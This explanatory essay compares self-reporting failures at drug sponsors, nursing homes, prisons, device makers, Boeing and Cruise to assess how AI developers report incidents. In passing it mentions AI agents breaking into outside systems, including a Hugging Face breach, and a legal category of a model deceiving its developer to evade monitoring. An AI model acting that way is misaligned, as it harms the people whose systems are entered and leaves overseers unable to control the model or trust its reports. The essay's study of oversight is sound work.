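Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

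Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, though the reviewers considered the evidence for this weaker. They had too little evidence to tell whether sponsorship affected findings about side effects.

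The usual quality checks didn't support the explanation that the sponsored studies were badly run. These studies did about as well as the others on checks such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, kept track of them and reported all the outcomes they had planned to measure. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

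A study can pass all these checks and still favour the sponsor because of the question it was designed to answer. A company could compare its new drug with too low a dose of a rival's drug, run the trial flawlessly and get a good result. The reviewers list the framing of questions, the analysis and the "spin" in the conclusions among the possible influences, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). A similar problem could affect outside reviews of AI incidents when the developer sets their scope, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

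Some of the difference may also have an innocent explanation, which is that companies pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. But this wouldn't explain why sponsored studies reached conclusions that matched their own results less often than independent studies did. That comparison rests on only six papers, and it can't separate researchers who fooled themselves from those who knew what they were doing.

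### An engineer reading a log

None of this research involved AI engineers. The auditors are probably the closest comparison, because they were professionals judging ambiguous cases for an employer with an obvious preference. If engineers' judgements shifted as much as the auditors' did, a developer's engineers would dismiss about eight more of every 100 borderline logs than reviewers working for an outsider would. That could add up to hundreds of cases at a company with thousands of ambiguous logs. The bias would make little difference to how engineers judged an event as clear as the Hugging Face break-in.

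Engineers could be more biased than the people in these experiments, since they have worked with their colleagues for years and may own millions of dollars in shares. They could also be less biased, because they can rerun a test or ask a colleague to check their reasoning. The auditors' cases were also hypothetical, but a field experiment in Gujarat, India, has studied auditors' conflicts of interest in real work.

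An engineer's role could also create the opposite bias. If acting for a buyer is enough to make someone undervalue a company, being hired to find misalignment may make someone too ready to see it. The label on an ambiguous log might then depend on which team reads it first.

Bias can also affect the rules for classifying incidents. Doctors and financial planners showed bias when judging conflict-of-interest rules for their own professions, according to Carnegie Mellon University. An AI developer that writes its own definition of an incident could be biased in the same way before anyone reviews the logs.

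*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing. If this happens at AI developers, penalties for lying will leave much of the problem unaddressed. A heavier penalty for concealing a break-in deters a company only if it knows the break-in happened. If an engineer sincerely recorded the break-in as a fault in the test, the company sees nothing to report and has no reason to fear the penalty.

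Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman make a similar objection to the heavier criminal penalties that the United States introduced for accounting fraud in 2002. They add that a possible punishment years away influences a person less than a client in the same room. They concede that nobody in their experiments faced punishment for fraud, so they couldn't test how well the threat works.

A penalty for classifying an incident wrongly, whether or not anyone lied, might do more. It probably wouldn't remove an individual engineer's bias, since the agents in the company sale stayed biased when they were paid for accuracy, though $3 is a small incentive. But it would give the developer a reason to send borderline logs to someone with no stake in the answer. Like a duty to report, it might also lead some developers to search fewer logs.

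## How much do paid custodians and manufacturers leave out of their own reports?

To measure how many events a real organisation leaves out of its reports, researchers need a second record of the same events, kept by someone the organisation doesn't control. Experiments on bias can't provide that number. For example, if hospitals treat 100 nursing-home residents for serious injuries after falls, and the homes report 57 of those falls, the homes have left out 43.

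Record-matching of this kind finds only events that appear in the outside record. If a resident falls and a nurse treats the injury without writing anything down, researchers can't count the fall. The outside record can also contain errors. If a hospital leaves the cause of an injury off its bill, a fall can be missing from the comparison. The method therefore produces a rate for one type of event, usually a serious one, and doesn't show why the organisation left anything out.

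The best data are on nursing homes, because American hospitals bill the government for treating most old people, and researchers can compare those bills with the homes' own reports. For prisons and medical devices, researchers have mostly had to use weaker comparisons.

### Falls in nursing homes

American nursing homes that accept Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer people, must regularly fill in a standard assessment of each resident. The home's own staff complete it, including a question on falls that caused a major injury, such as a broken bone. The federal agency that runs Medicare uses the answers to calculate each home's rate of serious falls, and publishes it on a website for families choosing a home. The rate for long-stay residents also counts towards the home's overall rating of one to five stars, along with other quality measures, staffing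 and inspections, and will affect some payments in future. A home that reports every serious fall will therefore look more dangerous than an equally safe home that doesn't.

When a nursing home resident goes into hospital, the home must file an assessment and the hospital bills Medicare. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) matched these assessments to the bills from 2011 to 2015. They found 150,828 falls with major injuries in the hospital bills, according to McKnight's, a trade publication. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them, according to UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website*.

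The US health department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), repeated the check for the year to June 2023 in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025). HHS OIG searched hospital bills for falls that had led to fractures, dislocations or serious head injuries, then looked for an assessment showing that a nursing home had discharged the same person within a day of the hospital admission. It found 42,236 falls, and the homes had not reported 18,369 of them, or 43%. The two studies selected their cases slightly differently, but there is no sign that reporting had improved in a decade. An earlier HHS OIG report, *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*, found that agencies caring for people in their own homes had left out more than half of serious falls.

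These omissions make the published rates misleading. Homes with the lowest published fall rates had left out almost two-thirds of the falls HHS OIG found, compared with about a third at homes with the highest rates. Part of this difference arises because leaving out a fall lowers a home's rate. But a family looking for a safe home could easily pick one whose staff don't report falls. One five-star home in New York had 13 serious falls and reported three. Its published fall rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%.

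In *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, Sanghavi and Chen (2023) compared nursing homes that had reported fewer than half of their long-stay residents' serious falls with homes that had reported at least 80%. Residents went to hospital after such falls at nearly the same rate, 1.2 per 100 at the low-reporting homes and 1.3 per 100 at the high-reporting homes, but the published fall rates were 2.6% and 3.7%, respectively. The low-reporting homes had slightly better ratings for quality of care, which depend largely on what homes report about themselves, but worse ratings for inspections and staffing, which depend on state inspectors and payroll data.

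The Medicare agency now plans to add information from hospital bills to its fall measure. Its expert panel split evenly over whether to count falls that appear only in the bills or to use the bills only to correct the severity of falls that homes had already reported.

### Conduct and staffing records in private prisons

Unlike a nursing home, which looks better if it records fewer falls, a prison company may earn more if it records more misconduct. Mississippi paid private prison operators a fixed daily amount for each occupied bed. A parole board of five state employees decided when most inmates left, and it considered conduct violations such as disobeying a guard or possessing contraband. The companies couldn't extend anyone's stay themselves, but their guards wrote up those violations.

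Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, studied 26,593 prison terms that began between 1996 and 2004, about a fifth of which included time in a private prison. Of the inmates who spent time in private prisons, 46% received at least one violation, compared with 18% of those who stayed in public ones. Private prisons held men with longer sentences, who had more time to break a rule, but the gap remained among men with equal sentences (37% and 18% for three-year sentences). After adjusting for offence, criminal history, age, health and other characteristics, Mukherjee estimated that time in a private prison raised the chance of a violation by 9 to 14 percentage points.

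Inmates in private prisons also stayed longer. The state might have sent them men who would have stayed longer anyway, so Mukherjee tested this using the sudden opening, expansion and closure of private prisons. The state filled new private beds within two weeks, so an inmate's chance of going to one depended partly on whether beds happened to open during his sentence. By this method, private prison added about 90 days to a man's stay, with a margin of error of roughly 50 days either way. Other methods gave 71 to 85 days. The state's choice of inmates is therefore unlikely to explain the longer stays.

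Mukherjee couldn't use the same test for violations, because data on them began in 2000, after most of the new beds had opened. Guards in private prisons may have written up inmates too readily. Harsher conditions may also have provoked more misconduct, or private prisons may have watched inmates more closely or recorded more violations to help get their contracts renewed. Guards in public prisons may have overlooked misconduct. Mukherjee raises these possibilities but can't tell them apart, because there was no independent record of how the inmates behaved.

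The paper includes a simple model of why an operator might delay a release. Suppose the state pays P dollars a day for an occupied bed, and holding an inmate costs the operator C dollars a day. Delaying a release by d days earns the operator (P − C) × d, but the effort costs M × d². M is larger when the state makes delays harder to arrange, for example by checking violations carefully. The most profitable delay is (P − C) / (2M) days. With an illustrative profit of $9 a day and an M of five cents, that is 90 days, and it would fall to 45 if better monitoring doubled M.

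This assumes the bed would otherwise be empty. Mississippi filled its private beds first and kept them nearly full, so an operator that released a man on time would probably have lost only a few days' pay before the next one arrived. Keeping a settled inmate might still cost less than admitting a new one, but operators paid by the bed had less reason to delay releases than the model implies.

The evidence of wrongdoing is much clearer at the Idaho Correctional Center, which Corrections Corporation of America ran under a state contract that required it to fill certain guard posts. In April 2013 the company admitted that employees had falsified records covering nearly 4,800 hours of staffing over seven months of 2012. Shift records listed some guards as working for 24 hours or more without a break. The false entries made vacant posts look staffed, so the state was paying for guards who weren't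 there. The company paid Idaho $1 million to settle in 2014, and federal prosecutors closed their investigation in 2015 without bringing charges.

### Deaths missing from official returns

The federal Death in Custody Reporting Act requires states that receive certain grants to tell the Justice Department about deaths in prisons, in jails and during arrests. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the returns for the 2021 fiscal year with public online lists. It found at least 990 deaths missing from the returns. States had disclosed 341 of these, all in prisons, on their own websites, and the other 649 were arrest-related deaths listed in a public database. Seventy per cent of the records that states did submit lacked at least one required detail.

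The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published these findings in September 2022 and mainly blamed the Justice Department. The department had moved the data collection from its statistics bureau to an office that administers grants.

States listed the 341 prison deaths missing from the returns on their own websites, so the omissions look more like administrative failure than concealment. Most of these deaths probably occurred in public prisons, since private companies hold only about 10% of American prisoners. The comparison can't detect deaths that appeared neither in the returns nor online, including any that an institution successfully hid.

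### Late reports about medical devices

Device manufacturers must report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that one of their products may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The rule also covers malfunctions that could injure someone. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million of these reports from September 2019 to December 2022. It compared the date the FDA received each report with the date the manufacturer gave for learning of the event. This comparison measures lateness, but it can't detect events that manufacturers never reported or late reports that they made look punctual by giving a false date.

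Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports on time and 13.5% late, and two-thirds of the late ones arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The remaining 15.5% (685,094 reports) had missing or invalid dates, so some of them may have been on time. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* includes them in its total of more than 1.2 million late reports. About 600,000 were late by the manufacturers' own dates.

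Three of the 3,028 manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports. Becton Dickinson filed 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%, according to Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. Thirteen of the more than 88,000 devices accounted for 50.4% of late reports, according to Medical Device Network. A company with many products in use will tend to file a larger share of the late reports even if it is no less punctual than its rivals. But the figures suggest that most manufacturers can meet the deadline most of the time.

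Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 of them (7%), all of which arrived in the month the company recalled the device. Everhart said in AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) that the batches suggest some manufacturers are holding back information, "maybe not in a nefarious way". The researchers note that companies may need time to verify an event, though the law doesn't excuse missing the deadline for that reason.

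Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of two million old service records, which it began after an inspection in March 2020, and that it had not held back customers' complaints. If so, the company had the information for up to two years without recognising that it needed to report it. The review also made it look worse in the study than a manufacturer that never checked its old records.

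Manufacturers filed about 7% of death reports late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. If they were mainly delaying the most damaging news, we would expect death reports to be late most often. This is only modest evidence against deliberate delay, because manufacturers often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices.

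Some manufacturers have gone much longer without reporting problems. Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021 because the foam inside them was breaking down. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports of problems before it notified the FDA.

### How much does money explain?

In HHS OIG's study of nursing homes, for-profit homes left 45% of serious falls out of their reports, non-profit homes 39% and government homes 33%. If the for-profit homes had reported as well as the non-profits, about 10% fewer serious falls would have gone unreported overall. If all homes had reported as well as the government ones, just under a quarter fewer would have.

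Even these differences may not be due to the profit motive, because HHS OIG didn't adjust for anything else. Rural homes left out 31% of falls and other homes 48%, a larger gap than the one between for-profit and government homes. Government homes may do better partly because of where they are. States differed even more, from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. HHS OIG thought some states might train or inspect their homes better.

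However, comparing for-profit homes with non-profit and government ones can understate the influence of money, because those homes also need income and good ratings. The New York home that reported only three of its 13 falls was a non-profit. Mukherjee makes a similar point about public prisons, whose budgets and jobs depend on the number of inmates. Public institutions may therefore have their own reasons to keep people longer or hide bad news.

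Concealment is also hard to distinguish from poor record-keeping. A home may not know how badly a resident was hurt, since the hospital makes the diagnosis. Sanghavi and Chen reduced this problem by counting only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital. Staff would usually have learned about a broken hip by then, and under the rules they should correct the assessment when they do. The homes still reported only 60% of these falls, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main explanation.

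But the pattern of omissions points more to poor record-keeping than to deliberate concealment. HHS OIG found that homes left out 27% of falls by long-stay residents and 54% of falls by short-stay residents. A home trying to protect its star rating would have more reason to leave out the long-stay falls, because those affect its stars, while short-stay falls appear on the website but don't affect the stars. Staff probably know short-stay residents less well and may lose touch with them after they go to hospital.

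Sanghavi and Chen also checked severe pressure ulcers, which count towards the ratings too, and found that homes reported 67.7% of them. In states where homes reported more of their falls, they tended to report fewer of their ulcers. Homes determined to hide bad news would presumably have left out both, but this isn't strong evidence because state averages can hide large differences between individual homes. In the 2020 study, homes reported 59% of white residents' falls and 46% of other residents' falls, but Sanghavi and Chen found better reporting of ulcers at homes with more Black residents. A motive to protect ratings wouldn't explain why the pattern reversed.

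Poor record-keeping can still have a financial cause. Nursing homes that reported most of their falls had about 9% more registered nurse time per resident than homes that reported few. A company that saves money on nurses may leave them too little time for paperwork, and the missing reports then improve its rating. This can happen without anyone deciding to hide falls, and managers have little reason to fix a problem that makes the home look safer.

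Invented entries are clearer evidence of intent than missing ones. A busy nurse can forget to record a fall, but the employees in Idaho can hardly have recorded thousands of hours of guard duty by accident. Most of the research, however, measures what people left out or sent in late.

### What carries over to AI developers

Nursing homes and prison companies, like AI developers, keep the main records of their own failures and earn money by continuing to operate. This conflict of interest can bias the records in either direction. Mississippi's prison operators stood to gain from recording more misconduct, while an AI developer usually gains from recording less.

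The people affected often can't complain effectively. About six in ten residents in the homes Sanghavi and Chen studied had Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. An inmate who disputes a violation has to contradict a guard. Someone whose computer an AI agent has entered may never find out, or may not know which company to contact. The agent can't dispute the developer's account of what it did before a regulator.

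The 43% figure doesn't carry over to AI developers. Thousands of nursing homes answer the same question about injuries that show up on an X-ray, while a few AI developers deal with very different events and have no agreed definition of an incident. Developers can also log an agent's commands automatically, whereas nursing homes rely on a nurse remembering to write down a fall. A developer with good logs therefore has less excuse for losing information, although finding one serious incident among millions of ordinary entries may be harder than noticing that a resident has broken a hip.

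The biggest difference is that AI has no equivalent of the bills hospitals send to Medicare. Those bills are useful because they identify the patient and the date, and because hospitals have their own reason to send them. Most harm from AI produces no such document. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that there is no standard way to track how people use AI systems and what happens as a result. This year's break-ins showed that developers' public accounts were incomplete, but nobody can calculate what share of incidents they left out.

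A small version of the nursing-home check might still be possible. Researchers could ask website operators and software repositories for their logs of AI agents' activity over a fixed period, then look for the same events in the developers' reports. They would need a reliable way to tell whose agent was responsible, which was difficult even for Hugging Face after a major attack. They would also find only agents that had reached someone else's systems. Cloud providers might have some records of activity inside a developer's own network, but those records may not show what a model was told to do. Some of these providers also own shares in the developers they supply.

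## What did the inquiries into Boeing and Cruise find?

Record-matching rarely shows why an organisation left something out. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, investigators read the companies' internal messages and interviewed their staff. This let them work out who had known what and when, and, in Boeing's case, how much money was at stake.

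### How Boeing's employees approve Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner. It has too few engineers to check everything, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the aircraft better, so the law lets it delegate much of the checking. The FAA keeps some items for its own staff and hands the rest to authorised representatives, employees of the manufacturer who act on the FAA's behalf. These representatives examine the tests and analyses for each system and decide whether it meets the safety rules. The FAA should then review their work, concentrating on the greatest risks, before it certifies the design.

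The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing paid and supervised the representatives who carried out these tasks. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 staff, roughly half of them engineers.

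Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's harsher judgements are open to dispute, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and presentations.

### What Boeing knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly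 until the pilots lost control and the planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had evidence of the danger six years before the first crash. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it didn't have to share the documents that recorded the result.

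In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They warned in their minutes that emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed with the plan. The FAA was approving the MAX as a variation on a 1967 design, so it focused its review on what had changed, and a system that sounded familiar would attract less attention.

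On 30 March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, said later that he hadn't known about the 2012 test, or that MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers.

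Some of those engineers asked the right questions. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think it was, although he recognized that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the aircraft badly out of balance. Boeing didn't change the design, and the committee found that the representative who raised the sensor problem in 2016 hadn't told the FAA.

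Boeing was also slow to disclose a broken cockpit warning. The warning was meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but in August 2017 Boeing found that it didn't work on most MAX aircraft. A representative accepted a plan to delay the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The FAA's rules didn't require this warning for safety, which may be why waiting seemed acceptable.

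After that crash, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix, and said it didn't have the data to justify grounding it. The Ethiopian crash followed three months later. The FAA sells no aircraft, so a direct financial stake can't explain its decision, although the committee thought the agency had grown too close to Boeing. The estimated risk was spread over decades, so it may also have looked small for the few months a repair would take.

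### The price of simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have taken airlines time and money. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. By early 2017, Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more. The FAA's decision was therefore worth at least $200 million to Boeing on this contract alone, and nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised all its options.

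Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computer-based airspeed indicator that pilots could compare with the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to a simulator requirement. In 2014, before the FAA had decided, Boeing announced that pilots wouldn't need a simulator course. The FAA provisionally agreed in August 2016 and estimated that pilots could complete the computer-based training in about two hours. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop the training.

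Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote in March 2017 that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training. That December he told a colleague that he was saving the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of it. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

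These messages and the Southwest contract connect a specific sum of money to a safety decision. Outsiders have no comparable evidence for the AI break-ins of 2026.

Boeing's staff were also under pressure to meet deadlines. The programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In mid-2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, asked for a pause in production because he feared that tired and rushed employees were making dangerous mistakes. Pierson told the general manager that the military would stop in that situation, and recalls the manager replying that the military "is not a profit-making organization". The committee had no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash. Boeing had, however, suspended MAX flights in May 2017 because of suspect engine parts, days before it delivered the first aircraft to a customer.

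### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, and more than 520 responded, roughly a third of the total. Of these, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. The causes they named included heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles. In addition, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Representatives with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but even if nobody else had experienced any pressure, the overall figure would be more than one in eight.

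When the committee asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97% of the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, which addressed the reporting procedure more than the pressure itself. Boeing's chief engineer said that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited and accepted Boeing's response to the survey.

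In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported a gap between what Boeing's senior managers believed about the company's safety culture and what other employees experienced. Boeing had reorganised its representatives so that managers had fewer chances to interfere with them. The panel considered this an improvement but warned that the company could still retaliate through pay and the rankings it used to decide furloughs. Employees also doubted that they could report problems safely.

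The FAA has since returned much of the authority it took from Boeing. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval of each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that its findings on production quality had been comparable in both sets of weeks, and that Boeing could again certify every new MAX and 787 from 20 July. In May 2025, it had already renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years.

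The alternating weeks were a sensible test, because lenient Boeing inspectors should have found fewer faults than FAA inspectors at the same factory. But Boeing's inspectors presumably knew that the FAA was comparing results, and may have been more careful than they will be in a few years. The test also concerned manufacturing faults, whereas MCAS was a design fault that the factory installed as Boeing intended.

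### The safety record under delegation

American regulators have delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do it too. Over the two decades before the crashes, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95%. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights. These figures would be hard to explain if letting manufacturers check their own work were as dangerous as it sounds.

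The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, was still citing the single death in May 2019, two months after the Ethiopian crash. The figure was correct because it covered only American airlines, so it excluded all 346 people who died on the two MAX flights, even though the FAA had certified those aircraft. Better pilot training, air traffic control and engines could also have improved safety, regardless of who checked the designs. The record is good evidence that flying can be very safe under delegation, but much weaker evidence that delegation made it safe.

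The FAA also changed the system during those decades. It used to appoint individual engineers to act for it, but under the arrangement it fully introduced in 2009, it authorises whole companies and has much less say over which of their employees do the work. The House committee pointed out that both the 787, which the FAA grounded in 2013 after battery fires, and the MAX went through this arrangement. But the committee looked only at Boeing, so it couldn't compare Boeing's record with those of other manufacturers under the same rules.

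### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet, according to Fortune (2024).

Cruise briefed several government bodies the next day. Its staff didn't mention the dragging aloud, but they played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included it, according to Cruise's summary of an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. The firm concluded that internet problems had probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before one of that day's meetings. Some of them hadn't told the colleagues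 briefing regulators, and those colleagues found out by watching the video with the officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the crash, according to IoT World Today. They were right that the other car had hit the pedestrian first, but Cruise could still mislead people about the injuries its own car had added. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only part of the event, and that another agency had told it about the dragging. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October.

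Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but found that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators in the briefings of 3 October. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's.

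The authorities punished Cruise for its written reports as well as its briefings. California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, fined the company $112,500 in June 2024. In September, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, for crash reports that left out the dragging. In November, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, under a settlement that let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms.

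The law firm's finding on intent concerned what Cruise said in meetings, while the criminal settlement concerned a written report, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. Still, someone who had only the firm's account in January 2024 would probably not have expected a criminal case.

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million. Losing its permits hurt the company far more, because it could no longer run driverless cars in California. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding.

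### Crash reports and Tesla's delays

Cruise filed its misleading report under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The order applies if a self-driving system, or a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, was running within 30 seconds of the crash. Originally, companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and send an update after ten days.

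NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, and they must report minor ones involving self-driving cars only if the damage exceeds $1,000. A crash involving driver assistance no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed. The Cruise crash would still have to be reported, because it injured a pedestrian. The longer deadline might even improve reports like Cruise's, since staff would have time to compare what they know.

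Two months later NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA formally requested information in September.

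Tesla's explanation is plausible, because repairing a data system would produce a batch of old reports, as a review of old records did for one medical device maker. It also raises the question of when a company counts as knowing about a crash. If a car transmits data about a collision and the company's software fails to process it, the company may say it had no notice, even though it built both the car and the software.

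The inquiry was apparently still open in July 2026, when Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* mentioned it. Artvoice also reports that Tesla kept the description of events confidential in 99.9% of its 3,763 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none of theirs. Tesla accounted for 85% of all driver-assistance reports, but this doesn't show that its system is more dangerous. Its large fleet sends back unusually detailed data, so Tesla can detect crashes that other manufacturers never hear about. Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate without reliable figures for the miles driven.

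### How small omissions add up

At both Boeing and Cruise, someone knew the important fact well before the regulator did. It failed to reach the regulator partly because each person who could have passed it on had a fairly ordinary reason not to. A Boeing representative could think that the rules didn't require disclosure of a simulator test. The chief project engineer could assume that the specialists had dealt with the sensor. A Cruise employee who had seen the full video could assume that the people going into the meeting had too. Cruise's staff had only hours to prepare, while Boeing's worked under a production schedule for years.

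This resembles what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, when staff on call knew about the agents' message board but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't. It is also a reason to be careful about looking for a single person who decided to hide a failure. But not everything at Boeing was an ordinary oversight. The employees who chose to call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim wrote that they did so to avoid extra cost and scrutiny.

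When many people in a company each leave out a little, a rule that names the facts a report must contain achieves more than a rule against lying. NHTSA would have been harder to mislead if its form had included a question about whether the vehicle moved after the first impact. But nobody can list every such question in advance, and before 2018 few people outside Boeing would have known to ask about MCAS.

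Neither inquiry shows how often companies leave out facts like these. The House committee obtained Boeing's emails because 346 people had died, and nobody has searched 600,000 pages about an aircraft that flew without trouble. Such a search might find similar omissions that never mattered, in which case omissions like Boeing's would be poor predictors of a crash. Hindsight also makes a warning from 2015 stand out from the thousands of other questions engineers asked at the time. In aviation, confidential reports from pilots about mistakes that ended harmlessly provide some of the missing evidence. To estimate how often manufacturers withhold something important, an investigator would need to read the internal messages of randomly chosen projects, including those where nothing went wrong.

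## What must AI developers report by law, and would safe harbours bring out more?

Cruise had to report its crash because a federal order required reports when a self-driving car injured someone, an event anyone could recognise. Frontier AI laws use vaguer terms, such as "loss of control". The developer is the first to decide whether an event fits these terms, because it holds the logs and the regulator usually has nothing to compare them with.

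### What the laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as any of four events:

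- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

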